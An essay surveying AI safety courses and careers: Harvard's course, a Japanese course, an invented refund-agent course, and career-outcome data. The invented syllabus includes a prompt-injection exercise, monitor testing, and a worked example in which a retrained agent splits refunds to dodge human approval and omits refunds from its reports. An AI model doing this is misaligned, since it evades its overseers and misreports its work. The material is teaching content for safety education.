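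### Harvard's breadth course

*CS 2881R* (Barak, 2025) describes a graduate course on AI safety taught at Harvard in fall 2025 by Barak, a computer scientist who also works part-time at OpenAI. He expected students to be comfortable with proofs and probability and able to train a basic neural network. Roy Rinberg, the head teaching assistant, writes in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard’s first AI safety course* that 274 people filled in an interest form. To help choose among them, the staff asked applicants to reproduce an experiment on how narrow training can make a model misbehave broadly. About 70 students took the course, half of them experienced undergraduates.

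The 13 weekly sessions moved between technical and social subjects. Students first studied how developers train language models, then attacks and security, and the written specifications of how a model should behave. Four sessions were mainly about society: content policies, economic effects, emotional reliance on AI, and military and surveillance uses. Others covered deception, interpretability and AI that speeds up AI research.

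*Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, an essay by Barak, might lead readers to expect a safety-engineering course. He argues that no single brilliant idea will make AI safe and that safety will require defence in depth. He also thinks detecting dangerous use is more important than refusing dangerous requests, because someone who wants a forbidden answer needs to get past the refusals only once but must avoid detection every time. His example of success is aviation, which has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights. But airlines took about 50 years to cut deaths per kilometre travelled roughly a hundredfold, and he does not think AI developers have that long.

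In the course, though, Barak listed defence in depth only under the session on attacks and security, along with other lessons from software security. He did not list hazard analysis or accident investigation under any session. Students therefore learned the engineers' conclusion that one safeguard is not enough, but got little practice in the methods engineers use to choose safeguards and check whether those safeguards share a weakness.

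The assignments were also mostly about models. For the midterm, students reproduced one of five research papers with a small change of their own. For the final project, they wrote a five- to ten-page paper and presented a poster. In most weeks, a few volunteers presented a small experiment on the lecture topic. But Rinberg suggested some projects with a social side, including testing how AI can assist scams and checking a theory of how misinformation spreads.

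#### What the students thought

The university's official course evaluation (Harvard, 2025) records responses from 44 of 65 students, or 68 percent. Only 35 of them, or 54 percent of the class, gave the course an overall rating. Their average was 4.43 out of 5, compared with 3.99 for the department. If the other 30 students had all given it a 3, the average would have been 3.77. The course was probably popular, but the rating does not measure whether students connected its parts.

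The comments are more informative on this point. One student wrote that the assignments felt "a bit disjoint from what happened in the class". Another found some lectures very speculative, especially those on social effects, and wanted more technical exercises. But a student who arrived interested in bias, privacy and the environment wrote that the course had clarified how technical research relates to such concerns. Rinberg also reports, from a staff survey that 21 of 69 students answered, that students had a clearer picture of how engineering, alignment and governance fit together. He used ChatGPT to summarize the answers, so this is a rough guide to what a minority of the class thought they had learned.

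Barak recognized the difficulty of combining the two while he was still teaching. In *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, he calls the course a "tasting menu" and worries that students learn less when the lectures become too philosophical. In one exercise that combined technical and social questions, groups wrote their own specification for a model. He found the discussion fascinating, but it ran much longer than planned, and he had to move the material on catastrophic risks to a later week.

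Barak's position at OpenAI also affects how well the course could teach the system-level framing. He disclosed it in the syllabus, encouraged students to use other companies' models, and invited speakers from several organizations. But the guest lecturers on content policies and on economic effects both worked for OpenAI. They know a lot about how such a company works, though it would be awkward for them if a student asked which of OpenAI's incentives weaken its safeguards.

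One student complained in the evaluation that the course treated the industry's safety work "as gospel", and that putting nearly every session on YouTube discouraged controversy. Of the 29 students who answered, 27 said they felt able to express their views on controversial topics. But students can feel free to speak and still hear mainly one side, so the complaint about the industry's work may still be valid.

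### A risk plan as the final project

Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen (2026), in *Beyond Prompting*, describe a seven-week course at a science and engineering university in Japan. They first compared courses at Stanford, Princeton, Berkeley and elsewhere, and found that these commonly teach how models work, then safety concepts such as robustness and alignment, and then how to test a model and propose remedies. Japanese courses put more weight on ethics and general literacy and gave students less practice in testing. The researchers call the comparison illustrative, and its ratings are rough. For example, they describe coding projects at Princeton that reproduce or extend technical safety papers, but rate Princeton's technical practice as "limited".

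Their own course had 35 students in 2024, mostly master's and doctoral students in science and engineering, with some exchange students. It met for three and a half hours a week. Students spent two weeks on machine learning, one on an overview of alignment and two on alignment methods and governance, with presentations in the fourth and seventh weeks. The course had no programming exercises because the students had such different backgrounds.

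The final project, worth half the grade, was a plan for dealing with one risk. Each team identified who might be harmed and how, chose a way to test for the problem, decided what would count as success and justified a remedy. This combines the framings better than a separate week on each, because teams had to connect a model's behaviour to the people it affects. But Tan and colleagues didn't ask for results, so a team could misjudge how a model would behave without finding out.

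Nineteen students, or 54 percent of the class, answered an anonymous survey at the end of the course. Sixteen said they had at least somewhat achieved the course's aims for reasoning about ethics and safety, and two said they had not achieved them at all. Tan and colleagues caution that satisfied students may have been more likely to respond. They did not test students before and after the course, or have anyone grade the reports without knowing who wrote them. One team later turned its project into a peer-reviewed workshop paper, which is encouraging, but it was one team out of seven.

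Some students wanted technical demonstrations, fewer guest lectures and more specific cases. In response, the teachers plan to replace one guest lecture with a single case that groups work through from risk to remedy, which is a small version of the shared-case design. Zare and colleagues, who studied six other courses, also favour cases and projects, but neither study compared a shared case with another way of teaching the same material.

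### A twelve-session illustration

The course below is a made-up example that nobody has tested. It is for master's students in computer science who can program in Python and have trained a small neural network. They meet once a week for three hours.

The whole course is about one agent, which handles refunds for an imaginary online shop. It reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and issues refunds of up to $100 on its own. A person must approve larger refunds, and staff check a random sample of the smaller ones the next day. Each team gets a working copy of the agent with invented customers and no internet connection, running on an openly available model.

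A refund agent is a good example for combining the two framings because neither can explain it alone. Customers' ratings are an obvious proxy for good service, and they reward an agent that gives money away. The shop also has spending limits, busy reviewers and a manager whose bonus depends on closing complaints quickly.

| Session | The shop and its staff | The agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find out who can issue, check and reverse a refund | Run it on 50 requests and read the logs |
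| 2 | List losses, hazards and safety constraints | Compare what the shop wants with what ratings measure |
| 3 | Draw the safety control structure | Compare its reports with what it did |
| 4 | Find the ways in which issuing or refusing a refund is unsafe | Pick the best-rated of 100 sets of instructions, then measure its errors |
| 5 | Find out who chooses training data and who can stop a release | Train it further on customers' ratings |
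| 6 | List the conditions that the shop takes for granted | Test it where following policy and pleasing customers conflict |
| 7 | Correct the control structure wherever a test contradicts it | Design a test for the most worrying unsafe action |
| 8 | Let another team attack the design | Hide instructions in customers' messages |
| 9 | Examine reviewers' workload, alarms and budget | Try a second model as a monitor |
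| 10 | Look for drift in six months of invented company records | Repeat earlier tests on a newer model |
| 11 | Decide whether the shop can reduce its staff | Decide whether it can release the retrained agent |
| 12 | Investigate a loss staged by another team | Replay the agent's decision with one fact changed |

The left-hand column follows STPA for the first four weeks, and the right-hand column gives students something to check the analysis against. In session 3, for example, they can ask Sourbut's question of whether an agent can change what its controllers see, then look in the logs for refunds that the agent left out of its report. Session 6 works like the experiment with the mouse and the cheese. An agent that follows policy and one whose goal is to please people will both give a refund to a customer who deserves it, so students can tell the two apart only by testing them with a customer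 who doesn't.

#### The assignment that forces the join

Each team keeps a risk register throughout the course. Only complete entries earn marks, and a complete entry has five parts: a way a loss could happen, a prediction about the agent, a test result, a design decision and the person who must carry out that decision.

For instance, a team sees in its control structure that refunds over $100 go to a person, who may take a day to answer. The team predicts that an agent trained on ratings will avoid the delay by splitting a $180 refund into two of $90. Suppose the original agent never splits a refund in 50 trials, but the retrained one does in seven. The team then requires the payment software to add up all refunds on an order before applying the limit, and assigns the change to the engineer who maintains the software.

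The control structure shows why the $100 threshold matters, but not whether the agent will split refunds to stay under it. A general test of the agent might not include a $180 refund. The team needs both the control structure and agent testing to find and fix the problem.

In session 11, each student individually writes a memo to the manager, who wants to release the retrained agent and reduce the reviewers from two to one. The agent issues 1,000 small refunds a day. Each reviewer checks 200 at random and, for simplicity, is assumed to catch every wrong one. In this example, the student's tests show that the share of wrong refunds rises from 1 percent to 3 percent after retraining.

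| Decision | Wrong refunds a day | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Release the retrained agent | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| Keep one reviewer | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Do both | 30 | 6 | 24 |

The retrained agent alone adds 12 missed refunds a day, and the staff cut alone adds two. Together they add 18, not 14, because the one remaining reviewer faces more errors. A student who adds the two separate effects will underestimate the total.

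The manager could easily miss the problem too. Reviewers catch only six wrong refunds, up from four, while the number they miss rises from six to 24. If the manager sees only the reviewers' reports, he or she might think that the shop has a slightly worse agent and one very productive employee.

The memo has to end with a condition for release. To keep missed refunds at six a day with the retrained agent, reviewers would have to catch 24 of the 30, which means checking 80 percent of all refunds. That would take four reviewers. The manager can then compare their wages with the value of happier customers, or pay for better training instead.

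### What the example displaces

A course that spends twelve weeks on one agent leaves out most of what other courses cover. Students miss the accident reports and traditional hazard analysis methods in MIT's System Safety course. They also miss debate, weak-to-strong generalization and nearly all of interpretability, which an alignment course would cover, and the broad view that many Harvard students valued, including military uses and the economy.

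The choice of agent causes a more serious loss. A refund agent can't cause a catastrophe, and a small open model may be too weak to deceive its overseers in ways worth studying. Students could finish the course believing that more reviewers can solve any problem. The attack in session 8 partly corrects this, since a customer who learns which refunds staff check can avoid those checks. A teacher could also replace the staged investigation in session 12 with the replays of Mythos 5.

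The work would take students more time than Harvard's course did. The 32 students who reported their hours in that course's evaluation averaged about five and a half a week outside class, and some wanted more assignments. Computing costs should be manageable. Rinberg reports that Harvard offered each group about $50 for the midterm project and $500 for the final one, and most students used much less. Staff time is the larger burden. Rinberg spent a great deal of time on Harvard's course, which had no simulated shop. This course would also need staff to build the shop and change its faults every year so that students could not copy old registers.

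### How a teacher would notice that it is failing

The students' memos are better evidence of whether a course combines the two than student ratings are, since a class can enjoy a course and still find its assignments disconnected from the lectures. A teacher can take five memos, cross out every test result and check whether each recommendation still follows, then restore the results and do the same with everything about the staff. If a recommendation still follows after either deletion, the student has not used both kinds of analysis.

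By session 7, at least one test should have led each team to change its control structure. If none has, the students may be learning the two subjects separately. The usual cause will probably be that the best programmers run the tests while their teammates draw the diagrams. The teacher can ask each student to explain a register entry that somebody else wrote, and can have teammates swap jobs for the second half.

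The course could also fail by teaching students only about refunds. To check, the teacher could give one version of the planted-fault test described earlier in the first week and another of similar difficulty in the last. Both versions should be about an agent that has nothing to do with shopping. Students who find more faults the second time, in both the agent and the organization, have learned something they can use elsewhere. If they improve on only one kind of fault, the teacher will know which column of the course needs more time.

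Finally, preparation may leave too little time for the subject, as it did in the summer programme of 2022. If teams are still fixing their software in session 3, the teacher should give them a working agent and, in session 5, an already retrained version of it. They would learn less about training but still have their own results for the memo.

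## Does the framing of a course steer students into different careers?

Alignment courses and safety-engineering courses lead toward different employers. It is much less clear that the framing causes this, because students choose their own courses and the published data on their careers has no comparison groups.

### Where the two routes lead

People who finish an introductory alignment course and want to work in the field often apply next for a research fellowship such as MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), which matches about 120 fellows at a time with about 100 mentors. MATS received about 2,200 applications for summer 2026 and made about 120 offers (MATS, 2026). Former fellows work at AI companies, AI safety nonprofits, government bodies and universities. BlueDot Impact offers grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people who leave a job to enter the field. It also tells applicants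 that hiring managers at the major AI companies and in governments recruit from its community.

Safety-engineering courses point students toward certification, regulated industries such as aviation, and assurance, the work of gathering evidence that a system is safe enough to use. One example is SAINTS, a doctoral centre in AI safety assurance at the University of York. Its *PhD in Safe AI* offers students free tuition, £20,780 a year to live on and a placement with one of more than thirty partners, which include companies, regulators and charities. Some partners expect to hire SAINTS graduates. York intends the degree to lead to safety jobs in industry, regulation and the public sector, as well as university research.

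One partner of the SAINTS CDT is NATS, which handles about 2.5 million flights a year through British and North Atlantic airspace. In the University of York's *SAINTS CDT partnership with NATS*, Sarah Dow, a research manager at NATS, says it will need to develop AI for its safety-critical systems and show that the AI is safe. She advises students to keep in regular touch with partners, partly because this can lead to jobs.

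SAINTS mostly takes the system-level view. Its director, Ibrahim Habli, argued in Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Doctoral training centre for next generation of safe AI experts* that methods for dealing with safety already exist and nobody needs to reinvent them. Ana MacIntosh, the centre's director of operations, calls AI an advanced tool and isn't worried about it running away by itself, a possibility that alignment courses spend weeks on. But SAINTS also recruits lawyers, philosophers and sociologists, and we can't infer what its students conclude from the opinions of two directors.

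It is too early to know where SAINTS graduates will work. According to the University of York's *Meet Professor Richard Wilson*, the first students began in September 2024. A full-time British doctorate of this kind usually takes about four years, so the first will probably finish around 2028.

Graduates who go into AI assurance may find that the profession is still taking shape and that they have to help establish it, whereas those who join an aviation company enter a long-established occupation. The British government estimates that the country's AI assurance market was worth £1.01 billion in 2024 and could reach £18.8 billion by 2035, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. The government's new consortium is meant to develop a code of ethics and a list of the skills practitioners need. The industry group techUK complains in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap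 Takes its Next Step* that the field still lacks an agreed standard of competence, a clear career path and a professional body.

### What the outcome data shows

The available outcome data comes from alignment programmes and from ML Safety Scholars, which taught alignment within risk analysis. BlueDot studied the careers of people it had accepted for its 2022 alignment course. Woodside surveyed the ML Safety Scholars at the end of their programme in summer 2022, and MATS surveyed former fellows in 2025, a year after an earlier survey.

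| Programme | People studied | Response | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot, 2022 | 342 people offered a place | Staff searched for everyone online; survey response rate not published | 123 in AI safety work about two years later, up from 18 |
| ML Safety Scholars, 2022 | Graduates only (63) | 100% | 44 thought AI safety a more important problem than before |
| MATS, 2024 survey | Alumni of the first four programmes | 46%, or 72 people | 10% said MATS had sped up a publication by more than six months |
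| MATS, 2025 survey | Alumni who chose to answer | 123 people; response rate not published | Most of the 106 analysed worked at AI safety organizations |

BlueDot Impact's study is the most informative because its staff looked up everyone they had accepted instead of relying on volunteers. BlueDot describes the 123 as 37 percent of the cohort, but 123 out of 342 is 36 percent. Also, 342 is the number of offers. The number of people who took the course is uncertain because BlueDot did not reliably record attendance in 2022. If it was 250, for example, 123 would be 49 percent.

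Of the 123, 84 percent either worked in the field before the course began (18 people) or had written in their applications that they wanted to (85), so the course did not give them the idea of working in it. BlueDot believes the course helped the 85 find good roles sooner, which is plausible.

The remaining 20 had either planned another career or made no plans. BlueDot concludes that none of them would be in the field without the course, although earlier in the same analysis it claims this only for most of them. Either result would be a good return, since the course cost roughly £150,000 (about £440 a student), or £7,500 for each of the 20. But BlueDot had to guess from their old plans and survey answers what they would have done without the course. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and some people with no interest in an AI career in January 2022 would probably have become interested anyway.

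BlueDot's staff also had to decide what counted as working on AI safety, and looked for signs that safety was a person's motive. An engineer who checks machine-learning software for an airline might show no such signs online. A count like this could therefore miss people who took the safety-engineering route, which is a problem for comparing the two routes.

BlueDot now advertises that 25 percent of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months. Judging how much of this is due to its courses would require knowing how many similar applicants find such roles without taking a course.

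Woodside's survey covered opinions and plans but not later jobs. Nearly all the graduates said they had joined out of interest in ML safety. The organizers had advertised on LessWrong and through groups in effective altruism, a movement in which many people already worried about AI. The programme made some students less keen to do safety research. Woodside did not think this was necessarily bad, since many had come to find out whether the work suited them.

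The MATS figures need the most caution. In the 2025 results, between 83 and 100 percent of respondents in each group of fellows were at AI safety organizations, but the accompanying commentary gives a range of 50 to 80 percent or more. At least half of every group were at leading AI companies, so the categories must overlap. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer and treats the survey as an upper bound on the program's effect.

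A low response rate can make the share of alumni who work in AI safety very uncertain. Suppose 46 percent of alumni answer a survey, as in 2024, and 80 percent of those who answer work in AI safety. The true share could be anywhere from 37 percent, if none of the others work in the field, to 91 percent, if all of them do.

### Four explanations

Suppose, despite these gaps, that most alignment students go to AI companies and most safety-engineering students go into assurance. At least four things could explain the difference.

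Students may choose courses that fit their existing career plans. Suppose 80 of 100 students in an alignment course already intend to work on alignment, compared with 20 of 100 in a safety-engineering course. If neither course changes anyone's mind and everyone gets the job they want, the shares working on alignment will differ by 60 percentage points. BlueDot's 85 hopeful applicants suggest that this self-selection has a large effect. Fellowships then select among their applicants. In MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, mentors ranked 15.1 percent of applicants who scored in the top fifth on one screening measure, compared with 3.8 percent of those in the bottom fifth.

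A course may also change what students want to do. BlueDot's 20 unexpected recruits may be examples, as may the ML Safety Scholars who came to think the problem more important. The effect was weaker among Australian secondary students who attended one-day workshops on AI and its safety. *AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students* (2026) compared surveys from before and after the workshops. The effect on students' ratings of their own knowledge was 0.445, while the effect on their interest in an engineering career was 0.119, where anything under 0.3 counts as small. The researchers suggest that one day may be too short to change career plans much. A semester might do more, but students may also learn about a subject more readily than they decide to make a career of it.

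A third possibility is that a course steers students through the skills it teaches. A student who has spent a semester on hazard analysis can do useful work at a rail company, and one who has trained and tested language models can do useful work at an AI company, whatever career either originally wanted. When MATS asked alumni how the fellowship had helped them, 32 mentioned research or technical skill, more than mentioned any other benefit.

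Finally, a course may matter mainly because of the people and money that come with it. In the MATS survey, 30 alumni mentioned a stronger résumé, 24 mentioned professional connections and 21 mentioned a reference from their mentor. MATS concludes that connections and credentials matter more than skill. That is true if the three are added together, but not if each is compared with skill separately. Most ML Safety Scholars said they would not have joined the nine-week program without its $4,500 stipend.

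Interviews with employers also suggest that contacts matter. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders, mostly about technical AI safety. Many organizations had too few senior people to supervise beginners, so a bad hire was too great a risk. Interviewees gave the most weight to having worked with a candidate or to a recommendation from a colleague they trusted. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references because, as one put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

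References could work against a safety-engineering graduate who wants to move into alignment. According to MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, applicants with a reference from an AI safety organization did better than others, while those with references from government or industry tended to rank lower. This was partly because the latter were often applying for policy places, where fewer people got ranked. References alone did not predict the outcome very well. Still, a graduate whose referees all work in aviation may have a harder time even if she knows as much about AI as her competitors.

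The existing surveys cannot distinguish between these explanations. A student might already worry about AI when she enrols, become more convinced during the course, learn to test models, and meet the researcher who later hires her. The data would show only one graduate with an AI safety job. If asked whether the course helped her, she would truthfully say yes, but she can't know what she would have done without it, or after a course that taught the same subject differently.

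*Do AI safety talent programmes work*, an audit of 17 programmes, found that none had published a study with a comparison group, a follow-up of rejected applicants or a randomized trial. The auditor estimates that such programmes have received at least $70 million, but adds that small teams without training in evaluation usually run them.

### How to test the effect of framing

To test the effect of framing alone, a university or a provider such as BlueDot could advertise one course on AI safety and randomly assign the people it admits to two versions. One version would start from hazards and control structures, and the other from agents with the wrong goal. Both would take the same number of hours and have equally good teachers. Because the assignment is random, any later difference between the two groups' careers would probably come from the version they took.

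A separate lottery should assign students' contacts. In each version of the course, half of the students would get introductions and small grants from alignment organizations, and the other half would get the same help from assurance employers. The table shows invented figures for the share of students working in alignment two years later.

| | Help from alignment organizations | Help from assurance employers |
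|---|---|---|
| Agent-centred version | 30% | 15% |
| System-level version | 25% | 10% |

In this example, changing the contacts makes a difference of 15 percentage points, compared with five for changing the framing. A teacher who saw these numbers would worry more about whom students meet and less about the order of the readings.

If all four figures were about equal, neither framing nor contacts would have much effect, and the differences between ordinary graduates would probably come from who enrols in which course. To distinguish changed interests from new skills, researchers would ask students about their preferred jobs before and after the course and give them practical tasks from both kinds of work, marked by employers who don't know which version each student took. The evidence separating interests from skills would be weaker, because only the course version and the contacts would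 be assigned at random, and students who become interested in a subject also practise it more.

To get a reliable result, researchers would have to follow every student they assigned, including dropouts, since one version might lose more of its doubtful students than the other. They would also need to define alignment work and assurance work before looking at anyone's job, and the people classifying the jobs shouldn't know which version each student took.

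The experiment would need about 330 students in each version of the course to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 25 and 35 percent. That is roughly twice BlueDot's 2022 intake. Detecting a five-point difference would take about four times as many students. A single university class could not provide enough students, but BlueDot, which counts more than 10,000 alumni, probably could over several rounds.

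A cheaper study could measure how a fellowship affects the careers of applicants near the admission cutoff. MATS put about 63 applicants on a waiting list in 2026, and researchers could compare the careers of those who never got a place with those of fellows who were narrowly admitted. MATS found that applications explain at most about a quarter of the variation in how mentors later rate fellows, so applicants on either side of the cutoff may be quite similar. The study would not measure the effect of framing, because the applicants who missed out did not take a different course instead.

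### Do employers want both?

Some job advertisements ask for only one of the two kinds of training, as the National Academies' account of two separate professional cultures might lead students to expect. OpenAI asks applicants for its *Lead Safety Engineer, Robotics* job to have deep expertise in product safety or a related discipline and experience with standards such as IEC 61508, which covers the safety of electronic control systems. The person hired will lead hazard analyses and failure mode and effects analyses, and write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI does not ask for knowledge of alignment. For a safety research job, Anthropic instead asks for experience in software, machine learning or research engineering and some familiarity with technical AI safety research.

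Other jobs combine the two. Applicants for OpenAI's *Threat Modeler, Preparedness* role should have a strong grasp of the alignment literature and deep experience of threat modelling, risk analysis or adversarial thinking, which they may have gained in security or safety. They should also think in systems and anticipate indirect effects. The person hired will develop models of several threats, including how people could lose control of AI.

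Early in 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute advertised similar work in *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*. As examples of useful expertise, it listed experience writing risk analyses or safety cases, in AI or another field, and deep familiarity with either cybersecurity or alignment research, including work on deception and oversight. An applicant would not need all of these. Judging from the advertisement, a SAINTS graduate with some alignment training would seem a natural candidate, but the institute has not said whom it hired.

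Safety cases also appear in jobs that sound purely technical. In the AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advertisement, the work is mainly about understanding what goes on inside models, but the person hired may also review AI companies' safety cases before they release a model. Reviewing a safety case requires knowing what makes such an argument convincing and being able to judge the evidence about the model, so someone who had studied only models or only safety cases would lack one of these skills.

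These advertisements show that jobs combining the two exist, but not how many there are. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* covers three years of AI safety and security jobs on a board run by 80,000 Hours, a careers organization. The board labelled 43 percent of them as needing research skills, 24 percent policy, 21 percent software engineering and 19 percent information security. At the leading AI companies, information security was the most common label, at 49 percent, which is encouraging for students who have learned the security mindset.

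The board has no label for safety engineering, however, so nobody can use it to count jobs for people trained in hazard analysis. 80,000 Hours also selects jobs it thinks could do the most good, so an airline's opening for a certification engineer may never appear there. A similar count on an aviation job board would probably make alignment look unimportant.

Employers in the field do not often name hazard analysis as something they lack, either. In the MATS interviews, they wanted researchers with better judgment about which projects to pursue, engineers who could navigate large codebases, and governance staff who understood how governments work. They also thought researchers would benefit from knowing which threats are plausible and what different approaches assume. A course that covers both framings could help with that. But MATS chose organizations it knew in AI safety, so the interviews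 provide little evidence about what regulators or manufacturers want.

A short course may teach enough about AI for many jobs outside research. Barnes (2025), in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, reports that, except for technical AI research, several respondents would hire someone with talent or one to three years of relevant experience who had taken a BlueDot course or fellowship. By that standard, a safety engineer with a few years in industry might need only modest alignment training to be useful to an AI safety organization, though the survey did not ask about safety engineers in particular.

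Job titles are a poor guide to which framing a job draws on. OpenAI wants to hire a *Software Engineer, Safety Engineering* to build software that measures risk and enforces safeguards on its models, while its robotics safety engineer will do the hazard analyses that students learn at MIT.
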